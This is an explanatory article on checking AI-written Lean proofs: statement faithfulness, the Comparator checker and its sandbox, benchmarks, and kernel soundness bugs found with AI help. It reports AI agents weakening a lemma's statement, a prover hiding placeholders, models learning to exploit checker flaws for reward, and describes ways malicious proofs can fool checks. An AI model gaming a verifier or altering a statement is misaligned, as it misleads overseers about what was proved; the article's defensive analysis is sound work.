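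The formal statement is in Tau Ceti, the library that only AI may write. Its file imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files. Buzzard estimates that only about 5,600 of these lines matter, those containing the relevant definitions. That is about one line for every 7,700 lines of proof, so checking the statement takes far less reading than checking the proof.

But 5,600 lines of specialised definitions are still hard to check. They include constructions of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. In November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully.

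### Why a finished proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification says what was meant. Most mistakes in the definitions would have made the proof impossible, so this is a good argument, even though it may sound circular to use a proof as evidence that it proves the right thing.

Suppose the file's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake. The real Monster, which is a finite simple group, would then be missing from the list. The statement "every finite simple group is on this list" would be false, and nobody could prove it if Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel works. The same is true of an accidental error in almost any entry.

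The argument doesn't work for mistakes that make the theorem easier. If the definition of the Monster were so loose that many other groups also fitted it, the list would be too long but would still include every simple group. The definition of "simple group" could also be too narrow and exclude some groups the theorem is supposed to cover. In both cases the statement would be true and could be proved.

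Some invented numbers show the effect:

| The formal statement is | Chance before anyone tries to prove it | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance after a proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88% | 80% | 97.2% |
| False because of a mistake | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| True but weaker than intended | 2% | 100% | 2.8% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The chance of a successful proof is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.724, and the right statement accounts for 0.704 of that, or 97.2%. The total chance of a wrong statement falls from 12% to 2.8%, but the chance of a weak statement rises from 2% to 2.8%, because weak statements are easier to prove. After a proof succeeds, readers should therefore look mainly for ways the statement could be too easy.

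Axiom's proof follows the published one through 100 milestones, which is also some evidence that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If a mistake in the statement had made the theorem trivial, the agents would probably have found a shorter proof, as Aristotle did for Problem 124.

All this assumes that the mistakes are accidental. If whoever writes the proof can also weaken the statement, as AI agents did with one lemma in the quantum complexity project, a successful proof is no evidence that the statement says what was meant.

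The argument also doesn't help with open problems. Nobody has proved the Hodge conjecture, so a mistake in those 10,000 lines could remain hidden for years.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Even a correct formal statement can mislead if it differs from the theorem in the paper. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems.

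Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but elsewhere in the same essay refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. The figures may differ because several papers can deal with the same problem. In its notes to the collection, quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the papers were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

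A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Formal checking prevents this sort of mistake, because the kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which connects topology with category theory, has the same problem.

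OpenAI never claimed that the code for these papers covered the main results. Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished when the company decided to publish. But a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that Lean has checked its main theorem. As of November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the written ones for many of the other papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect problems there.

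### Ways to check a statement

The most direct method is for an expert to read the statement. The expert must know enough Lean to realise that ℕ includes 0 and enough of the mathematics to notice a missing condition. Formal Conjectures requires this kind of review for every contribution, and Mathlib maintainers and other specialists also audited its first batch of problems, but the 14 unfaithful statements still got through.

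Authors can make the reader's job easier with test lemmas, which are small theorems that should hold if a definition is right. For a definition of "prime number", the tests might be that 2 is prime and that 1 and 4 are not. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 test lemmas, nearly all with proofs. They are good at catching errors in edge cases, but only in those that somebody thought to test. They also test definitions separately from the theorem that uses them, so they can miss errors in how the theorem is stated. For example, Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false even though Lean's natural numbers would pass any sensible test.

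AI provers can test the whole statement. DeepMind regularly has its system AlphaProof try to prove or disprove each entry in the collection. When it succeeds on a supposedly open problem, people inspect the result and usually find a misformalization. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence about whether the statement is correct. AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 audited statements in any of its runs, although four were impossible to prove as written.

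Another option is to have two people write a definition independently and then prove that the versions are equivalent. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives an example from topology. A collection of problems originally spelled out the meaning of "perfect set", and a later version used Mathlib's definition. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that the same sets satisfy both. After that, a mistake would have to be in both definitions, which can easily happen if both people misread the same textbook.

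This method works for definitions but not for finished theorems. In logic, two statements are equivalent if they are both true or both false, so any two proved theorems are equivalent. Lean would accept a proof that Fermat's Last Theorem holds if and only if 2 + 2 = 4, even though the two theorems mean different things.

Using definitions from a reviewed library leaves less new material to read. Mathlib's reviewers have already examined its definitions, and heavy use would probably have exposed a serious mistake. But an author can still choose the wrong definition or overlook a convention. Library definitions also change, so a statement that relies on them can change meaning when someone updates it to a newer version of the library.

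Language models can compare far more statements than experts can. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) has a model go through a problem one condition at a time, find the matching part of the formal statement, and mark each pair as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. The model is instructed to follow the rules of the formal language even when the symbols look right, which should help with cases like Buzzard's.

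*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* tested whether models could find the errors in 92 problems that people had already labelled. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to dismiss about three false alarms for each real error. The models did worst on mistakes in how a statement encodes the mathematics, which are also hard for people to see.

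It also isn't always clear what should count as an error. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its model to use the library's name for a standard notion if there is one. If the model writes out e² = e instead of using the name for "idempotent", the statement is graded as wrong, even though it is mathematically equivalent. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* criticises a formal statement about linear maps for omitting the textbook's assumption of finite dimension, which it calls essential. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts, so the formal statement is a true generalisation of the exercise.

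Many of these problems are easier to avoid if people agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof. The author then can't adjust the statement to fit what they managed to prove, and reviewers have time to correct it. The Formal Conjectures collection has already provided such a statement for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps, and for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI changed only technical details of the collection's statement, such as notation.

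Readers still need to know which statement was proved. The official prize problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people who talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without a force.

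## How is a proof from a possibly dishonest author checked?

If people agree on the formal statement in advance, a dishonest author can't replace it with one that is easier to prove. But the author can still try to make a bad proof appear to pass the check. Lean's manual therefore gives different advice for checking proofs from honest and malicious authors.

The manual defines an honest author as someone trying to write a valid proof. Their proof and its tactics may contain mistakes, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit a bug or damage the computer. The manual classifies AI-written proofs as malicious unless somebody has reviewed them.

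Breitner had seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted, but a model can exploit a bug without intending to. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, explains that a model in training tries millions of things, finds a flaw by chance and learns to repeat whatever earned a reward. Rute's example is DeepSeek's prover, with its hidden placeholders. Whoever receives such a proof can't tell whether a flaw came from malice or from trial and error, so it makes sense to use the same strict check for both.

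### A Lean file is also a program

A successful build is not enough to trust a proof, because when Lean builds a file, its elaborator runs the tactics in it, and authors can write their own tactics. According to the manual, this code can perform arbitrary actions. It could delete files, or change Lean itself so that later checks on the same computer give false results. Xena therefore put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, before trying to compile it.

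Editors also run the code, because they have to show which goals remain, so even opening a stranger's file to read it will run it. Niels Voss, another participant in Rute's thread, concludes that in extreme cases people should run the tactics on one computer and check the finished proof on another.

A file can also mislead readers without changing anything else on the computer. Rute posted two lines of Lean that appear to prove 1 + 0 = 0. They changed the meaning of the plus sign, so the theorem was true of a different operation, but Lean still displayed it as 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiled, and neither the list of axioms nor a tool that reruns the kernel revealed a problem. None of these checks compared the statement with a copy that somebody else had written.

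### Four levels of checking

The manual describes four checks, from the most convenient to the strictest. Each adds protection to the ones before it.

| Check | What it establishes | What it adds protection against | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | Unfinished proofs and honest bugs in tactics | Everything the file imports, including its axioms |
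| `#print axioms` | The theorem and everything it cites use only the listed axioms | Placeholders and added axioms in other files | The honesty of whoever wrote the imported files |
| Replay with `lean4checker` | The kernel accepts the saved proofs when it checks them again | Theorems that never went through the kernel | That the build didn't alter the computer or the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator | The submission proves exactly the trusted statement, using only permitted axioms | Deliberately deceptive proofs | The trusted statement, Lean's logic, Comparator, its sandbox and at least one kernel |

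The check marks are enough for everyday work with libraries from people the user trusts. However, Lean saves the results of a build in compiled files, and a bug in Lean's bookkeeping, or code that bypasses the kernel, can leave a theorem there that the kernel never checked. `lean4checker` replays the saved theorems through the kernel. The manual recommends running it automatically as part of a project's regular tests, partly to deter simple attacks. But the replay comes after the build, when a submission's code may already have altered the computer. The tool also has no trusted copy of the statement to compare against, so it accepts Rute's example.

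An earlier tool, *SafeVerify*, compares submissions with a trusted file. Its author, who posts as GasStationManager, wrote it with AI-generated proofs in mind. SafeVerify also replays the submission and checks its axioms, but it leaves sandboxing to the user and does not replay the files that the submission imports. In a project with many files, skipping the imports is a serious gap, because any of them could contain an unchecked theorem. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) therefore suggests running `lean4checker` on the whole project and SafeVerify on the main theorem.

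Rute had asked for an official tool that would do all of this, and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has since built Comparator. The manual says Comparator should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI. But it also recommends always using Comparator if a proof may be malicious. Since the manual's definition of malicious covers all unreviewed AI output, Comparator should be the normal check for AI-written proofs.

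### How Comparator works

Suppose someone offers a reward for a proof that the square of an odd number is odd. They write a challenge file, which contains the exact statement and a placeholder:

```
import Mathlib

theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (hn : Odd n) : Odd (n * n) := by
  sorry
```

Anyone can then submit a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof:

```
import Mathlib

theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (hn : Odd n) : Odd (n * n) :=
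  hn.mul hn
```

The solution could also contain thousands of other theorems. The person judging it tells Comparator which theorems to check and which axioms to permit, usually Lean's standard three. *Comparator*'s documentation describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox. A separate program then exports the result as a list of definitions, statements and proof terms.
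2. Comparator does the same with the solution. The sandbox lets the solution's code read files but write to very few places, mainly the project's build folder.
3. It compares the two exports. The theorem must have the same statement in both, and every definition the statement relies on must also be the same.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the contents of the solution's export through the kernel.

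The export contains only data, so nothing in the solution can run during the last three steps. Comparator avoids loading Lean's ordinary compiled files because the computer maps them directly into memory, and a specially made file could interfere with the program reading it.

For `odd_square`, the comparison covers the definitions of `Odd`, the multiplication in `n * n`, and the natural numbers. If the solution redefined `Odd` so that every number counted as odd, its proof might be valid, but Comparator would detect that the definitions differ and reject the solution. The same comparison catches Rute's altered plus sign.

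The theorem a solution proves must match the required statement exactly. A solution that proves `Odd (n ^ 2)` instead of `Odd (n * n)` fails, even though the two expressions are equal, and its author has to add a step that derives the required version. This is a minor inconvenience, but a looser test would be risky because any two proved theorems are logically equivalent.

If a proof may be malicious, the manual says to add an option that checks it with several separately written kernels. Lean ships with five, two of which are verified checkers. A false proof would have to get past all of them. This guards against errors in any one kernel, including past errors that, according to Lean's release notes, also affected Comparator.

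Comparator's guarantee depends on people using it correctly. The judge must control the challenge file and everything it imports. The judge must not have compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because the solution's code could have changed the challenge file. The sandbox depends on the operating system and hardware, and the instructions include a restriction to cover a known weakness in the sandbox.

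Some challenges ask for an answer, such as a number greater than 37, as well as a proof. Comparator can confirm that 38 qualifies. But if a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true or false, an answer that repeats the conjecture instead of "true" or "false" can also pass. Comparator doesn't check whether an answer is informative, so its documentation says that a person or another program must also examine these solutions.

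### FrontierMath Erdős

The research group Epoch AI used Comparator to judge AI models on unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the benchmark, which contains 68 conjectures from 65 Erdős problems, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

Other benchmarks of open problems require an object, such as a graph, that a specially written program can test. Mistakes in these programs can give wrong verdicts, and one benchmark's developers dropped two problems in July 2026 because they could not test solutions reliably. Comparator can check formal proofs for every problem, so developers don't have to write a new test for each.

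Each attempt uses two containers, which are isolated environments on a computer, and neither has network access. The model works in one, with full use of a command line, Lean, other mathematical software and an offline archive of 476,000 papers. Comparator runs in the other, which has a clean copy of Lean. Only the text of the submission moves between them, so nothing else the model changes in its own container can affect the verdict.

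Adamczewski and Bloom name six kinds of cheating that this arrangement should stop. The separate containers make it useless for a model to tamper with its working environment, and the sandbox confines malicious code that runs during compilation. Comparator's comparison catches submissions that prove a different statement or change a definition the statement depends on. The axiom check catches submissions that assume the result, and the replay catches proofs that bypassed the kernel.

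One problem in the benchmark is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value instead of a gap for the number, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is informative.

With a budget of $300 per attempt, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Four other models resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, including Erdős Problem 1, which dates from 1931. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the answer is no.

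Adamczewski and Bloom say that the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox must still be trusted. The formal statements must be trusted too. Fifty of the benchmark's statements come from Formal Conjectures. An AI system translated the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed each translation.

Mistakes in statements are more dangerous here than in a benchmark that accepts only proofs, because a model can disprove a conjecture that a mistake has made false and appear to have settled the original problem. Proving a statement that is too weak can also mislead people, and the audit of Formal Conjectures found both kinds of mistake. Bloom's work after the check is good evidence that Astra's five solutions didn't depend on such mistakes. He wrote an informal explanation of each and found a more natural way to present the argument for Problem 1, so he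 would probably have noticed if a solution had relied on a technicality.

### Faster checks and very long proofs

Comparator can be too slow for training, where a model may write thousands of proofs between updates. Chris Bailey objected to Rute's proposal for this reason. He thought full replay suited important results but not training loops.

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster alternative, a cloud service from Axiom Math that had handled over 500 million requests by June 2026. Its proof checker compares a submission with a trusted statement and rejects placeholders and unapproved axioms. Each request runs in its own sandbox. To save time, the checker doesn't replay the proof but assumes that every theorem in the file went through the kernel during the build. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore has no defence against code that adds a theorem without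 this check.

They tested three checkers on the same 1,000 requests, taken from the service's ordinary traffic, with a limit of ten minutes for each:

| Checker | Median time per request | Time for all 1,000 | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 seconds | 2.6 hours | 1,000 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 10.3 hours | 999 |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 42 hours | 938 |

AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which Comparator reached a verdict, accepting 58 and rejecting 880. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that AXLE accepted, but only because of how Lean names private helper theorems.

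This is reassuring about ordinary traffic, but the test was too small to rule out rare errors. A checker that wrongly accepts one bad proof in 500 would have about a 17% chance of rejecting all 880. The requests also came from people using the service normally, whereas someone who knew which defence AXLE omits could design a submission to exploit the omission.

A project can run the fast check on every submission and then run Comparator on those that pass. In this test, only 6% of submissions would have needed Comparator. Axiom Math's documentation page *comparator* describes it as a "slower, more thorough version" of the fast check.

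A single very long proof also takes a lot of computation to check. Even on the 96-core machine that Anthropic lent to Buzzard, the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). Buzzard then ran Comparator and reported that the proof "checks out". Few people have access to such a machine, so most have to rely on someone who does, but they don't have to rely only on Anthropic because Buzzard ran the check himself.

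AI agents wrote nearly all of Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote no Lean during the run except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier projects led by people. Anthropic rechecked all 29,511 theorems that the final result uses, and the checkers Comparator and Nanoda both accepted the proof. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the comparison confirmed the final statement matches the one already in Mathlib. To know what was proved, a reader therefore needs to understand only one line and a few Mathlib definitions, however long the proof is.

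Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100. He inspected them himself, and they defined a convenience tactic. This is weaker evidence than Comparator's result, because the agent could have missed something. But such a search could reveal even a failed attempt to cheat.

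### When half of the accepted proofs are false

Buzzard first heard of the Fermat proof in an email from a stranger, and he assumed the sender was a crank. He found out a week later that the proof was real.

His guess was reasonable, because most proofs of famous theorems from strangers are wrong. A prize of 100,000 marks, offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, according to Anthropic. The first correct proof appeared in 1995.

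When real proofs are this rare, even an accurate checker can accept as many false proofs as real ones. Suppose people submit 1,000 proofs of open problems and only 2 are real. The checker accepts both of these, but it also accepts 1 in 500 of the others. Then:

false proofs accepted = 998 × 1/500 ≈ 2

share of accepted proofs that are real = 2 / (2 + 2) = 50%

The checker gives the wrong verdict on only 0.2% of submissions, yet about half of the proofs it accepts are false. The result depends on both the error rate and the number of real proofs:

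| Real proofs among 1,000 | Bad proofs that slip through | False proofs accepted, on average | Share of accepted proofs that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 500 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 1 in 500 | 1.6 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99.5% |

These numbers are invented, but real proofs can be almost this rare. In the main run of FrontierMath Erdős, five models made 340 attempts and resolved two conjectures within the budget, or about 6 per 1,000 attempts.

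The union bound should be calculated from the chance that an error let a particular proof through, given that the proof passed. Using the checker's error rate on bad proofs instead would give 0.2% in this example, when the right figure is 50%.

There is no reason to think real checkers err as often as 1 in 500. Their errors are also not random, because a checker normally returns the same result each time it runs on the same file. An honest mistake is unlikely to coincide with a gap in the checker. But someone who finds such a gap may be able to use it on every problem, and the checker would then accept most of their bad proofs. The error rate therefore depends on who submits proofs and how much they have to gain.

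### Prizes, markets and training

A large prize attracts many bad submissions and gives people a reason to look for gaps in the checker. But the organisers have to examine only the submissions that pass, about four in the example, so they can have an expert study each one before paying. If the experts catch nine out of ten of the false proofs, 0.2 false proofs remain on average, and 91% of the surviving proofs are real. The organisers can also publish the files and wait before paying, so that other people have time to run their own checks.

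Automatic payment removes the opportunity to examine a proof before paying for it. TheoremMarketplace offers bounties for theorems through smart contracts, which are programs that release money when a condition holds, and checks the proofs with SafeVerify. If nobody examines a proof before payment, the market's security depends entirely on the checker and how its operators run it. The operators would have to provide their own sandbox and make sure that imported files are safe. Comparator would take longer, but a minute or two matters little when money is at stake.

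The same precautions can be justified even when an author has less to gain by cheating. *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a tool for marking students' Lean proofs, uses Comparator to confirm its verdicts. It rebuilds the relevant parts of each submission in a sandbox and replays them through the kernel.

A proof checker's errors do more damage in training because they affect what the model does next. GasStationManager pointed out in Rute's thread that the checker defines the reward. If half of the accepted proofs are false, half of the rewards reinforce whatever got a false proof accepted. False proofs can become more common as training continues, because a flaw in the checker may work on many problems while a real proof may solve only one.

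This is a reason to be cautious about AXLE's main argument for speed. Xin and colleagues say that skipping replay rarely causes problems for typical AI-generated proofs, and their test supports this. But a model trained against the fast check for long enough might stop producing typical proofs. AXLE's sandbox would limit damage to the computer, but the model could still earn rewards for false proofs.

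Developers can reduce this risk without running Comparator on every proof by using it to recheck a random sample of the proofs that earned a reward. If 1% of those proofs are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. At Comparator's median speed in Axiom's test, checking 300 proofs one after another would take about eight hours. If the recheck finds a false proof, the developers should fix the faster check and return to a version of the model from before it learned the trick.

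## What if the kernel is wrong?

Every check of a Lean proof ends with a kernel, a program that can contain mistakes. A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Someone who knows of one may be able to use it to prove any statement.

On Xena, Kevin Buzzard describes two opposite reactions to the papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, and agrees with neither. Some people take the code as a guarantee that a paper is correct. Others conclude that a successful check means very little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and may have more, and because AI systems exploit whatever earns them a reward.

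Soundness bugs matter less than they seem to for proofs from honest authors. The ones found in Lean's official kernel in the summer of 2026 affect only deliberately constructed input. After a fix, anyone can also run old proofs through the corrected kernel, and those that pass did not depend on the bug. A journal that learns that a referee was careless can't recheck its old papers as easily.

### The bugs that AI systems found

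People used to find soundness bugs only rarely. Breitner says that people found very few in Lean over many years. Rocq had several, and Isabelle had some too. Work on lean4lean, a checker for Lean proofs that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, also exposed one.

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to look for more proofs of False. He found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and some in independent checkers for Lean.

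On 22 July Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such code already has cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, which keeps a submission's code away from the kernel.

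The next bug got much more attention because it involved a famous problem, the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no placeholders, and both the official kernel and Nanoda accepted it. Kumar knew it was not a real disproof. He co-wrote Candle, a verified checker that his company uses, and published the file as part of the company's launch.

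The official kernel did not fully check nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. A family tree, for example, can consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees, one for each child. This definition is nested because "family tree" appears inside another type, the list. To check it, the kernel first replaces the list with an auxiliary type. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that this replacement could remove an argument the definition never used, and the kernel then failed to check that argument's type.

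On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug also worked against Comparator. Lean4lean had the same gap, because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's treatment of inductive types.

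Nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel missed, but it had a different gap. When an expression extracted one component from a structure, Nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file passed a week-old version of Nanoda.

Nobody could have triggered the Collatz bug with ordinary Lean source, because the elaborator would have reported an error. Some people therefore suggested restricting the features that let users' programs send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker can bypass the elaborator anyway, for instance by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

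Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched for more bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August he had found several other mistakes in the official kernel. Lean's developers fixed them all, and Nanoda caught every one. Selsam later reported three further flaws that he had found with OpenAI's internal models. Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed them, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes what was missing in each case:

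| Missing safeguard | Did Nanoda have the flaw? | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel stored comparison results in a way that let earlier questions change later answers | No | Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models also caught it |
| When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it was not | Yes | lean4lean probably does not have it |
| Nothing stopped a counter in Lean's runtime from overflowing | No | Only checkers that use Lean's runtime could have it |

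The first flaw came from a shortcut in how the kernel stored the results of equality tests. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes misses a true equality. It may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to confirm that a equals c. The kernel stored its results in groups, so after confirming the first two equalities it also accepted the third. The same test could therefore give different results at different times, and the parts of a definition might then not fit together. The corrected kernel stores each result only for the pair it compared.

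Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it has to stop people from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, two equal proofs that contained the numbers 3 and 5 would make 3 equal to 5. The flaw that Nanoda shared was that the kernel skipped this safeguard when it could not work out whether an expression was a proposition. It should have rejected the expression.

The last flaw was in the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts how many places still use each object to determine when it can reuse the object's memory. If this count overflowed, the runtime could reuse the memory too early. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False. Version 4.34.0 also rejects old versions of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean's results unsound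 in rare cases.

### Can one file fool two checkers?

In March 2026 de Moura wrote that at least one independent kernel had caught each bug. This may still be true after the summer. An up-to-date Nanoda rejects Kumar's file, and lean4lean probably rejects proofs that exploit the flaw about propositions. But the recipient must have run the right checker. Someone who relied on the official kernel and Nanoda would have missed the flaw about propositions, and someone who relied on the official kernel and lean4lean would have missed the Collatz bug.

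Multiplying the failure rates of two checkers can make them seem much safer than they are. Suppose each wrongly accepts 1 in 100,000 of the bad proofs that honest authors submit. If the failures are independent, only 1 in 10 billion of those proofs will be accepted by both.

This calculation doesn't apply to an author who can aim at each checker. If both have a gap and the author knows how to use the two together, the author can write a file that passes both every time. It makes no difference how rarely an honest mistake would do the same. What matters is the chance that both checkers have a gap the author can find. Suppose this chance is 10% for each at any given time. Then, if the gaps are independent:

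chance that both have a usable gap = 10% × 10% = 1%

These numbers are invented, but the result is 100 million times larger than 1 in 10 billion. The author can also wait for an opportunity. If each month had an independent 1% chance of providing one, the chance of at least one within a year would be about 11%.

The gaps may not be independent either. The second factor in the product should be the chance that the second checker has a usable gap given that the first one does. If that chance is 50% instead of 10%, the result rises from 1% to 5%. Checkers can share gaps because one author copied another's method, as with lean4lean and the Collatz bug, or because both checkers run on the same software. Two people can also separately make the same mistake when implementing the same complicated rule.

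Some pairs of bugs can't be exploited together. Each checker reads the whole file, so anything that exploits a bug in one must also pass the other. Kumar's file passed both because the official kernel never checked one expression, so that expression only had to pass Nanoda. A bug that let through only one kind of mistake would be harder to combine with another bug.

Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found within days of each other, though he can't rule out that his AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that the models had become good enough to find such bugs. If he is right, this is another reason to expect failures to coincide, because people can use a new model to search every checker at once.

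A second checker is still worth running, because an attacker must then find more bugs and make them work together. De Moura concludes that people must keep all their checkers up to date. An old version is a particularly poor defence, since attackers can use published fixes to find its bugs.

### What the Lean Kernel Arena tests

The Lean Kernel Arena uses a bug found in one checker to test all the others. Its developers added tests for Kumar's exploit and for a related case that Arthur Adjedj had raised.

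Lean's *Checker "kiota"* gives the results for a kernel written from scratch in Rust. Of 97 files that a checker should reject, kiota rejected 95 and declined to process the other two. Of 150 valid files, it accepted 147 and declined three, so it gave no wrong answers. It took 37 minutes to check Mathlib, about 10% longer than the official kernel.

Another 30 tests have no agreed answer, and kiota accepted 14 and rejected 16. Two checkers can disagree about such cases even if neither can prove False. Somebody who runs several checkers should therefore investigate a disagreement before concluding that the proof is bad, but should not accept the proof in the meantime.

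These results show that kiota avoids the known mistakes, but they can't rule out mistakes that nobody has discovered yet. The arena's 36 checkers also aren't all independent of each other, because programmers often start from an existing checker. According to the kiota page, kiota is not a modified copy of Nanoda.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Breitner thought the real solution was a verified checker, which would rule out programming mistakes like those of the summer. Carneiro had been working for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct but had not finished it, and Breitner wondered whether there was a quicker way.

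On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to modify Nanoda so that it would justify each step in set theory. Whenever the checker simplified an expression, for example, it had to prove that the old and new versions stood for the same set. Nobody would need to know whether the checker contained bugs, because a wrong step would have no justification. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but constructing the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and he gave up on it.

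A verified checker needs only one proof, which covers every file it will ever read. The first such checker written in Lean is con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This rules out a proof of False, as the translation of Lean's logic into set theory does.

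The theorem allows con-leche's rules to differ from the official kernel's. Con-leche could reject some valid proofs, or accept a step that the official kernel rejects, as long as the result still has a model. In practice, con-leche accepts all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, and it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler produces from it. A mistake in the compiler or the runtime could still make con-leche accept a false proof. To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron depends on a different compiler and runtime, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to affect both programs.

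| Checker | Property with a proof | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | Set theory, Lean's compiler and runtime, the hardware |
| con-ron | Its Rust code follows con-leche's algorithm | Set theory, Aeneas, Rust's compiler and runtime, the hardware |
| lean4lean | Parts of the checker follow Lean's rules | The parts without a published proof, Lean's compiler and runtime, the hardware |
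| Candle | It accepts only valid theorems in HOL Light's logic | Set theory, the hardware |

Carneiro's proof about lean4lean did not yet cover inductive types when Kumar published his file. De Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the bug. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the work but that nobody had published it yet. Con-leche already has such a proof, but one for lean4lean would still be useful. Lean4lean's code closely follows the official kernel's, so trying to prove it correct could expose mistakes in the official design.

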